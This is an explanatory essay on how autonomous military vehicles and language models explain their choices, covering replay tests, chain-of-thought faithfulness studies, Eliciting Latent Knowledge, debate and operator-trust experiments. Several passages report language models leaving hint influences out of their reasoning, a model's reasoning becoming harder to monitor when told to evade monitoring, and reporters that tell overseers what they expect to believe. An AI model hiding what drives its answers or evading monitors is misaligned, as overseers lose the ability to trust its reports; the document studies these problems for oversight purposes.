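Suppose a survey drone turns back halfway through its mission and reports that its battery was low, at 22%. Engineers rebuild the moment from the log and replay it 100 times with a full battery. They vary the wind and sensor noise slightly each time, because many networks give identical outputs for identical inputs. The drone still turns back in 92 of the replays, so in those cases something other than low charge was enough to send it home.

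The engineers also need to know how often the drone turns back when they leave the battery alone. Suppose it does so in 97 of another 100 replays. The effect of the low battery is then

effect = 0.97 − 0.92 = 0.05

With 100 replays in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the battery may have had a small influence or none.

It would be tempting to conclude that the report was false, but two very different networks could produce these results. The engineers can tell them apart by changing the radio signal as well:

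| Times the drone turned back in 100 replays | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 22% charge, weak signal (as recorded) | 97 | 97 |
| Full battery, weak signal | 92 | 92 |
| 22% charge, strong signal | 11 | 95 |
| Full battery, strong signal | 6 | 4 |

Network A responds to the signal and almost ignores the battery, so its report gives the wrong reason. Network B turns back for either reason, so "the battery was low" is true but incomplete. An operator who recharged the drone and sent it out again would be surprised when it turned back at the same place. Debrief could miss reasons in the same way. Testing combinations of factors avoids this, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten factors that can each take two values have 1,024 combinations, so engineers would have to choose which ones to test.

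They must also choose realistic changes. A drone halfway through a long mission never has a full battery, and a network may respond strangely to a combination that was absent from its training data. Setting the charge to 60% would be a fairer test. The result also depends on the simulator, since a replay that leaves out the real cause, such as glare on the lens, cannot reveal it.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

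Some language models write out steps of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the record of reasons that other networks lack. A language model might plan a mission or write the report on it, so it matters whether the chain of thought includes what actually influenced the answer. Researchers have mostly tested this by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

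In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek's R1, and included hints about the answers, some correct and some deliberately wrong. A hint might say that a professor favoured answer A. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when Claude used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. The rates were lower for potentially harmful prompts, at 20% and 29%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

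The models did not need to write anything down to follow these hints, so Anthropic's researchers limit their conclusion to tasks that do not require written reasoning. A model that must work through 20 steps to plan a route may have to write down more of the reasoning it relies on. Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful for monitoring if it tends to contain warning signs when a model is about to misbehave.

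Later work has produced very different figures. In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 models that anyone can download and run, covering 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training predicted this rate better than its size did. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reported the influences it should have resisted and left out the rest could badly mislead an investigator.

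The companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined models' working separately from the final answers that users read. In 11.8% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the working nor the final answer mentioned the hint. More than half of the final answers did not mention it. In many cases, therefore, a commander who read only the final report would miss an influence that an investigator could find in the working.

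The two papers are hard to reconcile on some points. *Lie to Me* reports a 35.5% acknowledgement rate for hints that appeal to consistency, while the companion paper finds that 72.2% of such cases acknowledged the hint in the working alone. Differences in scoring probably explain much of this gap. A keyword search will credit a model that mentions a hint and then claims to ignore it, whereas a stricter judge will not. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An army that asked a supplier for a faithfulness score would need to know how the supplier had scored the cases.

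Anthropic has also reported that some of its later models no longer use the hints, which would leave nothing to measure, although *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the tests remain useful. Other researchers intervene in the reasoning itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting a model many times from different points in its reasoning to find where a hint begins to shift the answers, a method that closely resembles the drone's replays. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants an invented reason in the model's working, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and checks whether the model later discloses it. The planted text affects the answers, but the models do not report its influence.

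OpenAI's recent experience suggests that written reasoning will not necessarily become easier to rely on as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

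Outside experts also worry about how developers build the models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until models did all their reasoning in numbers that nobody could read. Investigators would then have the same problem with such a model as they have with the survey drone's network.

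All these results come from language models, most of them answering exam questions, and none come from the controller of a fielded vehicle. A network that turns camera images into steering commands usually writes no reasoning. The results apply most directly to a vehicle whose plans or reports come from a language model, and they give its commander good reason to ask for replays as well as the written account.

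### When the machine knows more than its supervisor

The researchers in these experiments knew which hint they had planted, but a commander may have to judge a report about something that only the vehicle has observed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu ask how to train a system to report what it knows in such a case. Here a system "knows" something if its internal state carries the information and it uses that information to make its predictions.

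"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks right. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI might nevertheless represent the theft internally, because predicting the video required predicting what the thief would do. People would like to ask it directly whether the diamond is still there.

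The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the network, a reporter, on questions that people can answer for themselves, but two kinds of reporter would do equally well. One translates the information in the network into plain language, while the other predicts what a person looking at the same evidence would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers when people have judged correctly, so training cannot distinguish them. They differ only when people are wrong or cannot tell, which is when people need a reporter.

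Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. A reconnaissance drone might have video, thermal and radar sensors, while its supervisors mostly see the video. Suppose analysts label 10,000 recorded scenes as containing real launchers or not, and inflatable decoys fool them in 300. A reporter that always gives the network's correct finding agrees with the analysts on 9,700 scenes, while one that predicts what the analysts will believe agrees on all 10,000. If the engineers reward agreement, they favour the second reporter, which will call the next convincing decoy a launcher even when the drone's radar has detected that it is hollow.

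Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies, such as penalizing reporters that are too complicated or take too long to compute. For each remedy, they tried to describe a possible network on which it would fail, and they succeeded every time. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, which critics can fairly call a very demanding standard. Ordinary training might well produce the truthful reporter most of the time. But a commander could not confirm this from the answers, because in the cases that matter nobody has the correct answer to compare them with.

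Some experiments are encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They fitted simple statistical tools called probes to the models' internal numbers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. This shows that the correct information can be accessible even when a model is trained to answer wrongly. However, the researchers had built the errors themselves and knew the right answers, and a probe for a military network would also need examples with reliable answers.

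An army could produce some of those examples in exercises by setting out real launchers and decoys and recording what the drone observes. It could then train the reporter on what was there instead of what analysts thought was there. This would remove the 300 errors and reward the truthful reporter for those scenes. It would give less assurance about an enemy's new type of decoy, since no exercise could have included it.

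### Debate between models

As another remedy, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) propose in *AI Safety via Debate* that two models argue for different answers before a human judge, with both trained to win. They hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose, because a judge who might not find a flaw in a long argument alone can often recognize it when the other model points it out.

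In a debate about the survey drone, one model might defend the report that the drone turned back because of low charge. Its opponent could cite the same logs to show that the drone had flown on with less charge the week before, and suggest running the replays with a strong signal. The judge could check both points without understanding the network.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debating models could read the text and quote from it. With debate, accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker language models acting as judges. The judges were in a somewhat similar position to a commander, because the debaters had information they lacked. But the judges also had verified quotations from the story, and commanders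 seldom have such reliable evidence on a battlefield.

Other results are more mixed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had text that the judge could not see. When the debaters had no extra information, whether debate beat an unaided judge depended on the task.

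A more basic objection is that a dishonest debater can build an argument too large to check. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater breaks a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, one of which must be wrong, and the honest side knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires certain stability assumptions, roughly that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in the estimates along the way, and a real investigation may not meet them.

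Debate can also fail if both models come from the same developer and learned from the same data, because they may make the same mistake about how the drone's network works, and neither will challenge it. An investigator could reduce this risk by using models from different companies and giving both access to the replays. Even then, training a model to win over a judge encourages it to be persuasive, and a tired officer may reward persuasiveness.

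### Systems that keep learning

So far, engineers have been questioning the same network that made the choice. Most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them, but a continual-learning system keeps adjusting itself with new data after deployment. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej explains that certification becomes less meaningful as such a system changes, because a certificate establishes that the system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. Areej notes that recent reports of drones attacking without human operators in Ukraine are not cases of weapons learning from the battlefield.

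Evidence about a system's explanations would go out of date in the same way. Suppose the survey drone passes its faithfulness tests in March and then learns during every flight. By June the network may respond to the radio signal instead of the battery, while the program that words its reasons still lists the battery as the reason. A simpler model that engineers fitted in March would describe a policy the drone no longer uses. If each drone in a fleet learns separately, testing one would not show whether the others' explanations are faithful.

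As with a planner, replaying a choice would require the exact version of the network that made it. If the drone updates its network every 10 minutes on a six-hour mission, it produces 36 versions. A network of 5 million numbers takes up about 20 megabytes, so the drone could store all 36 versions in less than a gigabyte. A language model with 7 billion numbers takes up about 14 gigabytes, so 36 versions would need about 500 gigabytes. The drone could instead save the changes between versions, or the data it learned from, if engineers could reliably rebuild each version from them.

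The training data would also be part of the explanation. Areej points out that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive system observes. Suppose an enemy parks 40 decoy launchers along a road for a week, and the drone learns to give that shape a low score and then flies past a real launcher. "The object scored 0.30, below the threshold of 0.80" is a faithful explanation of that choice, but the commander also needs to know that the score was 0.90 a week earlier and what lowered it.

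Static systems share some of these problems, because engineers update them. Kohler reports that the X-62A's team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. But people decide when such a change takes effect and can test the new version first. An army could keep that control over a learning vehicle by letting it collect data in the field, retraining it only at base, and repeating the replays before each release. The vehicle would take longer to adapt to a new decoy, perhaps days longer, but one known version of the network would have made every choice on a given mission.

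## What explanations do for the person supervising

An operator can be given a faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision. The operator has to decide whether to let the vehicle carry on, often within seconds and with other work to do. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve that decision, mostly by putting people in charge of simulated vehicles that sometimes give bad advice.

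### Calibrated trust

An operator has calibrated trust in a machine if he or she relies on it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, give names to the possible results:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Proper use | Disuse (too little trust) |
| Machine is wrong | Misuse (too much trust) | Proper disuse |

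They also allow for an operator who rightly rejects the machine's plan and then replaces it with another bad one. Explaining the rejected plan does little to prevent that.

Average trust is a poor measure of how well supervisors tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose a scout vehicle proposes 100 changes of route, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Sergeant Cole accepts 80 with little regard to their merits, 64 of them good and 16 bad. Sergeant Marsh also accepts 80, but 76 of hers are good and only 4 are bad. Counting the bad proposals they rejected, Cole decided correctly 68 times and Marsh 92 times. Yet their acceptance rates are identical, and a questionnaire about how far they trusted the vehicle might not distinguish them either.

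Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise when a machine reveals more about itself. If it reports that a sensor is unreliable, trust should fall. In one experiment, justifications restored people's trust in a robot better than explanations did, but this is no evidence that justifications improved anyone's judgement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's reports unchecked, leads to misuse in two ways. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong report, such as sending a rescue team to a heap of clothing because a drone labelled it a person, even though the video shows otherwise. An operator makes an error of omission by never looking at the video and so missing a casualty that the drone failed to report. Explanations are better suited to preventing errors of commission, because when the drone reports nothing, there is no message for an explanation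 to accompany.

Inexperience, a heavy workload and a machine that is usually right encourage this kind of complacency, according to *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The paper also notes that complacency is hard to diagnose, because people who accept bad advice may instead realize that they know too little to overrule the machine. Sergeant Cole would have been right 80 times instead of 68 if he had accepted every proposal. Accepting a wrong proposal shows bias only if the operator had evidence against it and did not use it. An explanation can supply such evidence, though it can also reassure someone who should have kept looking.

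### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what an interface should show. They call it the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It adapts a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides awareness of a situation into perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The model applies this to the operator's awareness of the machine:

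- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty in that prediction.

For the supply vehicle with two routes, Level 1 would show that it is taking route 2. Level 2 would add that route 1 is 10 minutes faster but more exposed. Level 3 would give the expected arrival time and the 12% chance of detection, perhaps with a warning that the estimate is based on old reports.

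Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but an operator can use the levels separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. This is plausible, but Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, found that none of the five experiments then available had tested it.

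The value of Level 3 is easiest to see when mistakes have unequal costs. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had people search simulated buildings as fast as possible, with a robot advising them on which armour to wear. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. If *p* is the chance of gunmen, the average times are

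light armour: 3 + 20*p* seconds; heavy armour: 7 seconds

The two are equal at *p* = 0.2. Suppose the robot recommends light armour because a building is probably safe, with a 25% chance of gunmen. The searcher should still wear heavy armour, even though the building will turn out to be safe three times in four. In hindsight those three decisions would look like disuse, so even a very good operator's record will include some apparent disuse. The searcher could not have worked out which armour to wear from the recommendation alone.

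### When the operator knows something the machine does not

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that most clearly favours explanations. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through 24 missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a second-best alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report.

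Every participant used three displays, each for eight missions. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and sensor coverage of the vehicles it had picked. The third showed all of this and what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses the rates Bhaskara reports. The first row is calculated from the gains she gives, and the last two columns from the share of wrong recommendations.

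| Display | Accepted a right recommendation | Rejected a wrong one | Accepted overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Participants accepted about the same share of recommendations throughout, but they became much better at choosing which to accept. Reasons helped them accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, while statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong ones. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a heavier workload.

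The agent's mistakes were easier to catch from its explanations, however, because the reasoning it displayed was accurate and it went wrong only when it lacked information the participant had been given. A commander will often know something the vehicle doesn't, for instance after hearing by radio that a convoy has changed its destination. But when the scout vehicle mistook a baker's truck for a rocket launcher, its Level 2 display would have given the operator that same mistaken identification as the reason for the pursuit.

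### A robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations from a robot that could be wrong about what it saw. Participants searched a simulated town in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Participants could then put on protective gear, which took 30 seconds, or go straight in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and restarted the mission.

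The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140, each of whom worked with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so some of their "safe" verdicts were wrong. In each set of three versions, one gave only its verdict, one added its confidence as a percentage, and one added what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

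With the faulty robot, participants who heard only verdicts completed 52% of their missions, compared with 97% for those who also heard the robot's confidence and 94% for those who heard its sensor readings. Explanations also raised the share of correct decisions, but they did not significantly change how often participants followed the robot's verdicts.

These averages conceal what happened to the wrong verdicts, but a rough estimate is possible. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. Let *f* be the percentage of all decisions in which a participant followed a wrong verdict. The percentage followed is then the right verdicts followed plus *f*, and the percentage correct is the right verdicts followed plus the wrong ones rejected, which is 16.7 − *f*. Subtracting one from the other gives

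*f* = (followed − correct + 16.7) / 2

For participants without explanations, *f* is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2 = 9.5, or 57% of the wrong verdicts.

| Faulty robot gave | Correct decisions | Verdicts followed | Right verdicts followed (estimate) | Wrong verdicts followed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71.9% | 74.2% | 78% | 57% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 87.0% | 81.5% | 91% | 34% |
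| Verdict and confidence | 91.9% | 84.6% | 96% | 28% |

The estimates assume the same error rate in each group, which may not be exactly true because failed missions restarted. They suggest that explanations reduced both misuse and disuse. Participants without explanations overruled the robot so often when it was right that they would have done better to always obey it, which would have been correct about 83% of the time.

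Explanations also raised trust in the faulty robot, even though they exposed its bad camera. Its score rose from 4.31 to more than 6 on a seven-point scale, close to the perfect robot's 6.18 to 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. That trust is reasonable as long as the explanations keep coming. But if the link degraded and only the verdicts got through, an operator who trusted a faulty robot that much could be in serious trouble.

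The confidence percentages produced the best decisions, but a participant who heard "I am 78% confident" could not tell from it that the camera was broken. Participants who heard such statements still rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions at 5.51 out of 7. They knew when to be careful but could not have reported the fault to an engineer. The percentages worked because the other sensors were sound, so when the robot missed a gunman, conflicting readings often lowered its confidence. A decoy that fooled every sensor at once would have produced a wrong verdict with high confidence.

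When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Participants overruled it in 6.6% of decisions when it gave no explanation and in 12.2% when it stated its confidence. The difference could be due to chance, but stating less than full confidence might plausibly lead people to overrule a robot that is right.

### Several short reasons

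The operator of an underwater vehicle may get only a list of possible reasons for its behaviour, because the link is poor and the interface cannot determine which one applies. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested how to present such answers using the MIRIAM chat interface. They recruited 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles or their software and divided them into three groups of seven. Each person watched three recorded missions in which an operator asked why the vehicle was, or was not, doing something.

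One group read several possible reasons in detail, such as that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve its data. Another group read only the most likely reason, in the same detail. A third group read several reasons in a few words each, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix". This third group gave the highest ratings for how well the answers helped them understand the vehicle, averaging 5.86 out of 7, compared with 5.31 for several detailed reasons and 5.00 for a single one. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

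Showing people one reason at a time worked worst when the program changed its answer partway through a mission as more data came in. To them the program seemed to reverse itself, while people who had seen the whole list had already read the reason that turned out to be right.

The finding is modest because the ratings measure how well people felt they understood the vehicle, and the robot with the faulty camera shows that this feeling can be very wrong. Each group also had only seven people. All of them knew the subject well, which may be why they had little use for detail. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on a music recommender, whose users needed no special training and did best with answers that were both complete and detailed. A newly trained operator might be more like those users.

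The same paper cites a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami on context-aware software, which adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings. Answers to "why" questions improved both understanding and trust, while answers to "why not" questions improved only understanding. The experiment did not involve a vehicle, so the result is at most suggestive. But the lack of a gain in trust is no reason for a commander to value "why not" answers less, since an explanation of why a vehicle did not stop at a checkpoint may rightly make the commander warier of it.

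### When more information made things worse

Wright and colleagues found that one extra detail could undo the benefit of an explanation. Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while answering messages from headquarters and watching for threats. An agent suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six were wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the road ahead, and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago the report behind it had come in.

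Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. Adding the age of the report encouraged complacency again. Wright and colleagues think the detail was ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or spread, and a busy participant had no way to tell which. An investigator would want the age of a report on record, but an operator needs to know what follows from it, such as that fog in this valley usually lifts within three hours.

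In Bhaskara's account of the convoy research, participants who saw only the agent's reasons accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but gave the agent the lowest trust scores. Those who also saw the age of the report gave the highest scores. The statistical evidence for this pattern was weak, but an army that chose its interface by trust scores would have picked one with which participants accepted more wrong suggestions.

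In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people more information about the task by showing possible hazards on the map for the suggested route as well as the current one. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Operators who can see what lies on both routes have less need for the agent's reasons, so improving the map may sometimes help them more than improving the explanation.

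The evidence on displaying uncertainty is divided. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, it greatly helped participants reject bad plans. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, also found that performance rose when the display showed uncertainty, although users seemed to find the interface harder to use. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people watched a robotic member of an infantry squad. Those who saw its predicted outcomes scored highest on questions about its reasoning and what would happen next, but those who also saw uncertainty had no significant advantage over any other group. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. Differences between the displays probably explain part of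 the disagreement, since a sentence about fog is easier to act on than a half-transparent block on a map. People also seem able to make better decisions with information about uncertainty even when they do not much like having it.

Extra workload is a more obvious worry, because somebody has to read the explanation. In the experiments Bhaskara reviewed, questionnaires detected no increase in workload, but in one experiment people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more to read. That delay could matter a great deal under fire. Akash and colleagues cite other research in which fuller displays raised workload or distracted people from critical details.

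Their remedy is an interface that adjusts how much information it shows to the operator's trust and workload. It estimates trust from how often the operator agrees with the robot, and workload from how long each response takes. They report that this improved performance over a robot that always showed the same amount. In a military vehicle it would create a new problem, because software would control how much its supervisor learned, based partly on how readily the supervisor had agreed with it. An accident board would need a record of what was on the screen at each moment, as well as what information the vehicle had.

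### From simulated missions to real ones

Most of the participants had little in common with the soldiers who supervise military vehicles. Wright and colleagues recruited participants through a university, and their average age was 21. Only one of the 140 people who worked with Wang's robot was on active military service. Trained operators might be quicker to spot a bad recommendation, or more used to following the system they were issued. Nobody could get hurt in these experiments, and the researchers dismissed three people from the convoy experiment because they fell asleep.

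The machines in these experiments were also simpler than the vehicles that armies are now buying. When an agent suggests one of two routes, or declares a building safe or dangerous, its supervisor only has to accept or reject the answer. The operator of a vehicle that changes its goals partway through a mission may first have to work out that there is something to question. The explanations were also short, fixed messages that matched what the simulated agent had computed. No participant had to judge a fluent paragraph from a language model that might have left out what actually influenced a choice. The gains are therefore best read as evidence of what accurate explanations can do.

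In addition, all the participants acted as operators. None was a commander reviewing a finished mission and deciding what to entrust to the vehicle next, with an hour to think and no video feeds to watch. The warnings about overload may not apply to such a commander, who could well find it useful to know how old a report is.

The biggest difference between the experiments and field use may be how often the machine fails. The agents in the experiments gave wrong advice in between a sixth and three-eighths of cases, which kept participants alert and gave researchers plenty of errors to count. An army would not field a vehicle that was wrong so often. If a vehicle errs once in 200 decisions and its operator reviews 40 a day, the operator will see an error every five working days on average. Long runs of sound explanations breed complacency, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether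 people would still be reading the explanations when an error came.

Errors that occur once in every 200 decisions would be hard to study in a laboratory, since collecting 100 of them takes 20,000 decisions. An army could study them more easily by planting faults in routine exercises over several months, without telling operators when to expect them. It could give explanations to only some of the operators, then count how many planted faults each group caught and how many sound decisions each group overruled.

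## When there is no time or no link for questions

In most of those experiments the machine waited for an answer, and the link never failed. A real vehicle may act before anyone can read a sentence, or its operator may have too many vehicles to question each one. The enemy may jam the radio, and an explosion may destroy the vehicle along with its records.

### Less time than it takes to ask

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to put a question to a vehicle and read the answer. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, has a top speed of 80 km/h, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*. At that speed, it covers about 440 metres in 20 seconds. An operator who questioned its choice of target when it was 500 metres away from that target would have two or three seconds left to act on the answer.

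Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can fire within fractions of a second, so its operator can only ask questions beforehand, such as which objects it will treat as attack drones.

Sometimes there are too many targets for people to check each one carefully. The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, Ukrainian software that finds up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, which people then validate. Checking 12,000 assets for 20 seconds each would take 67 hours, or about two analysts working 40 hours a week. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 analysts. The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" what they cannot re-examine. An army could solve this by employing more analysts or accepting fewer targets, but extra staff would not give anyone time to question an Octopus in flight.

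A quick approval may satisfy a rule that a human must approve each target. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### More vehicles than one person can question

The figures in this example are invented. One operator supervises 20 vehicles, and each makes 30 consequential choices an hour, such as changing its route or dropping a goal. Together they make 600. At 20 seconds per question, the operator can ask at most 180 questions an hour, enough for 30% of the choices. With 100 vehicles and 3,000 choices, the share falls to 6%. In general,

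share questioned = 3,600 / (seconds per question × vehicles × choices per vehicle per hour)

An operator who wanted to question every choice could supervise only six vehicles. The army could assign four operators to the 20 vehicles, or 17 to the 100, but it would lose much of the saving in personnel that makes such vehicles attractive. If answers were short enough that each question took six seconds, one operator could get through all 600 choices, but would have almost no time to think about any of them.

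Even 30% is optimistic, because it assumes the operator does nothing else and the choices are spread evenly over time. If an artillery barrage makes all 20 vehicles change route in the same minute, the operator needs 6 minutes and 40 seconds to ask about every change. The last vehicle may have finished its detour before the operator asks about it.

### Reporting only exceptions

The operator could save time by having the vehicles report only unusual choices, meaning those in which the software has low confidence or that come close to a limit in the orders. Suppose that 2% of all choices are bad and that questioning a bad choice always exposes it. Suppose also that the vehicles report 10% of their choices and that these include three-quarters of the bad ones.

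| Per hour (invented figures) | 20 vehicles | 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 600 | 3,000 |
| Bad choices | 12 | 60 |
| Bad choices found by asking at random | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Choices reported as exceptions | 60 | 300 |
| Bad choices among the reports | 9 | 45 |
| Bad choices found by asking about the reports | 9 | 27 |

With 20 vehicles, the operator finds more than twice as many bad choices and needs only 20 minutes of each hour to do so. A hundred vehicles produce too many reports for one person to handle, but the improvement is still large.

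However, the operator never learns of three of the 12 bad choices. These will tend to be the ones the software made confidently, like the scout's pursuit of the baker's truck. The errors may also have a common cause. If the enemy sets out a new kind of decoy and every vehicle confidently mistakes it for a launcher, all 12 bad choices could go unreported while 60 reports about sound choices keep arriving. The operator would then find no errors, fewer than by asking at random, and would have good reason to think the fleet was working well.

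The operator therefore has to trust the machine's selection of what to report, and an army should test that selection as carefully as it tests the explanations. The selection is easier to check if people write the conditions in measurable terms, as the commander did when ordering the evacuation vehicle to report any detour that added more than 5%. The army could later check a log to see whether the vehicle had complied. This works less well for a condition such as "report any attack near civilians", because the vehicle must first recognize the civilians.

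The operator could also spend the remaining 40 minutes questioning 120 of the 540 unreported choices, picked at random. In the decoy example, that would uncover two or three of the 12 errors in the first hour, enough to raise suspicion. The operator of 100 vehicles has no time left for this.

Silence is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that nothing unusual has happened or that the vehicle has lost its link. A regular "all well" signal would distinguish the two, but the vehicle would have to keep transmitting.

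### Jamming and radio silence

An enemy can detect a vehicle from its replies to questions, and can jam the exchange or try to tamper with it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that an autonomous version of the Molniya drone emits almost nothing because it needs no connection to an operator. He warned that Ukraine's drone detectors could not give adequate notice of it, Báo Hà Tĩnh reports. *Armele invizibile ale Moscovei*, a Romanian news report, explains that most of these detectors listen for control signals, and that the drone has no radio link or satellite navigation signal for jammers to disrupt.

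The Romanian report calls the drone almost impossible to shoot down by conventional means. That seems exaggerated, since УНИАН's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом* reports that Ukrainian units brought some down with interceptor drones in late June. But the units said the drones were hard to detect.

This is a good argument against adding a transmitter to a vehicle that would otherwise be silent, but it is much weaker for a drone that already sends video. A written answer of 200 characters is about 1,600 bits, which a 2-megabit-per-second video link carries in less than a thousandth of a second. Russia has fitted some Molniya drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which let operators control them from much farther away and make them harder to jam.

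A vehicle can also receive messages without sending any. A commander could then order it to turn back, unless the enemy was jamming the signal, but could not find out why it had changed course.

Losing the link also doesn't oblige an army to let the machine choose its targets. Outlook India points out that a drone can navigate through jamming and still need an operator to approve the target. If no approval arrives, it can return or land. This is technically possible, but the army would have to give up some attacks.

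### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the account to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. That figure is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center.

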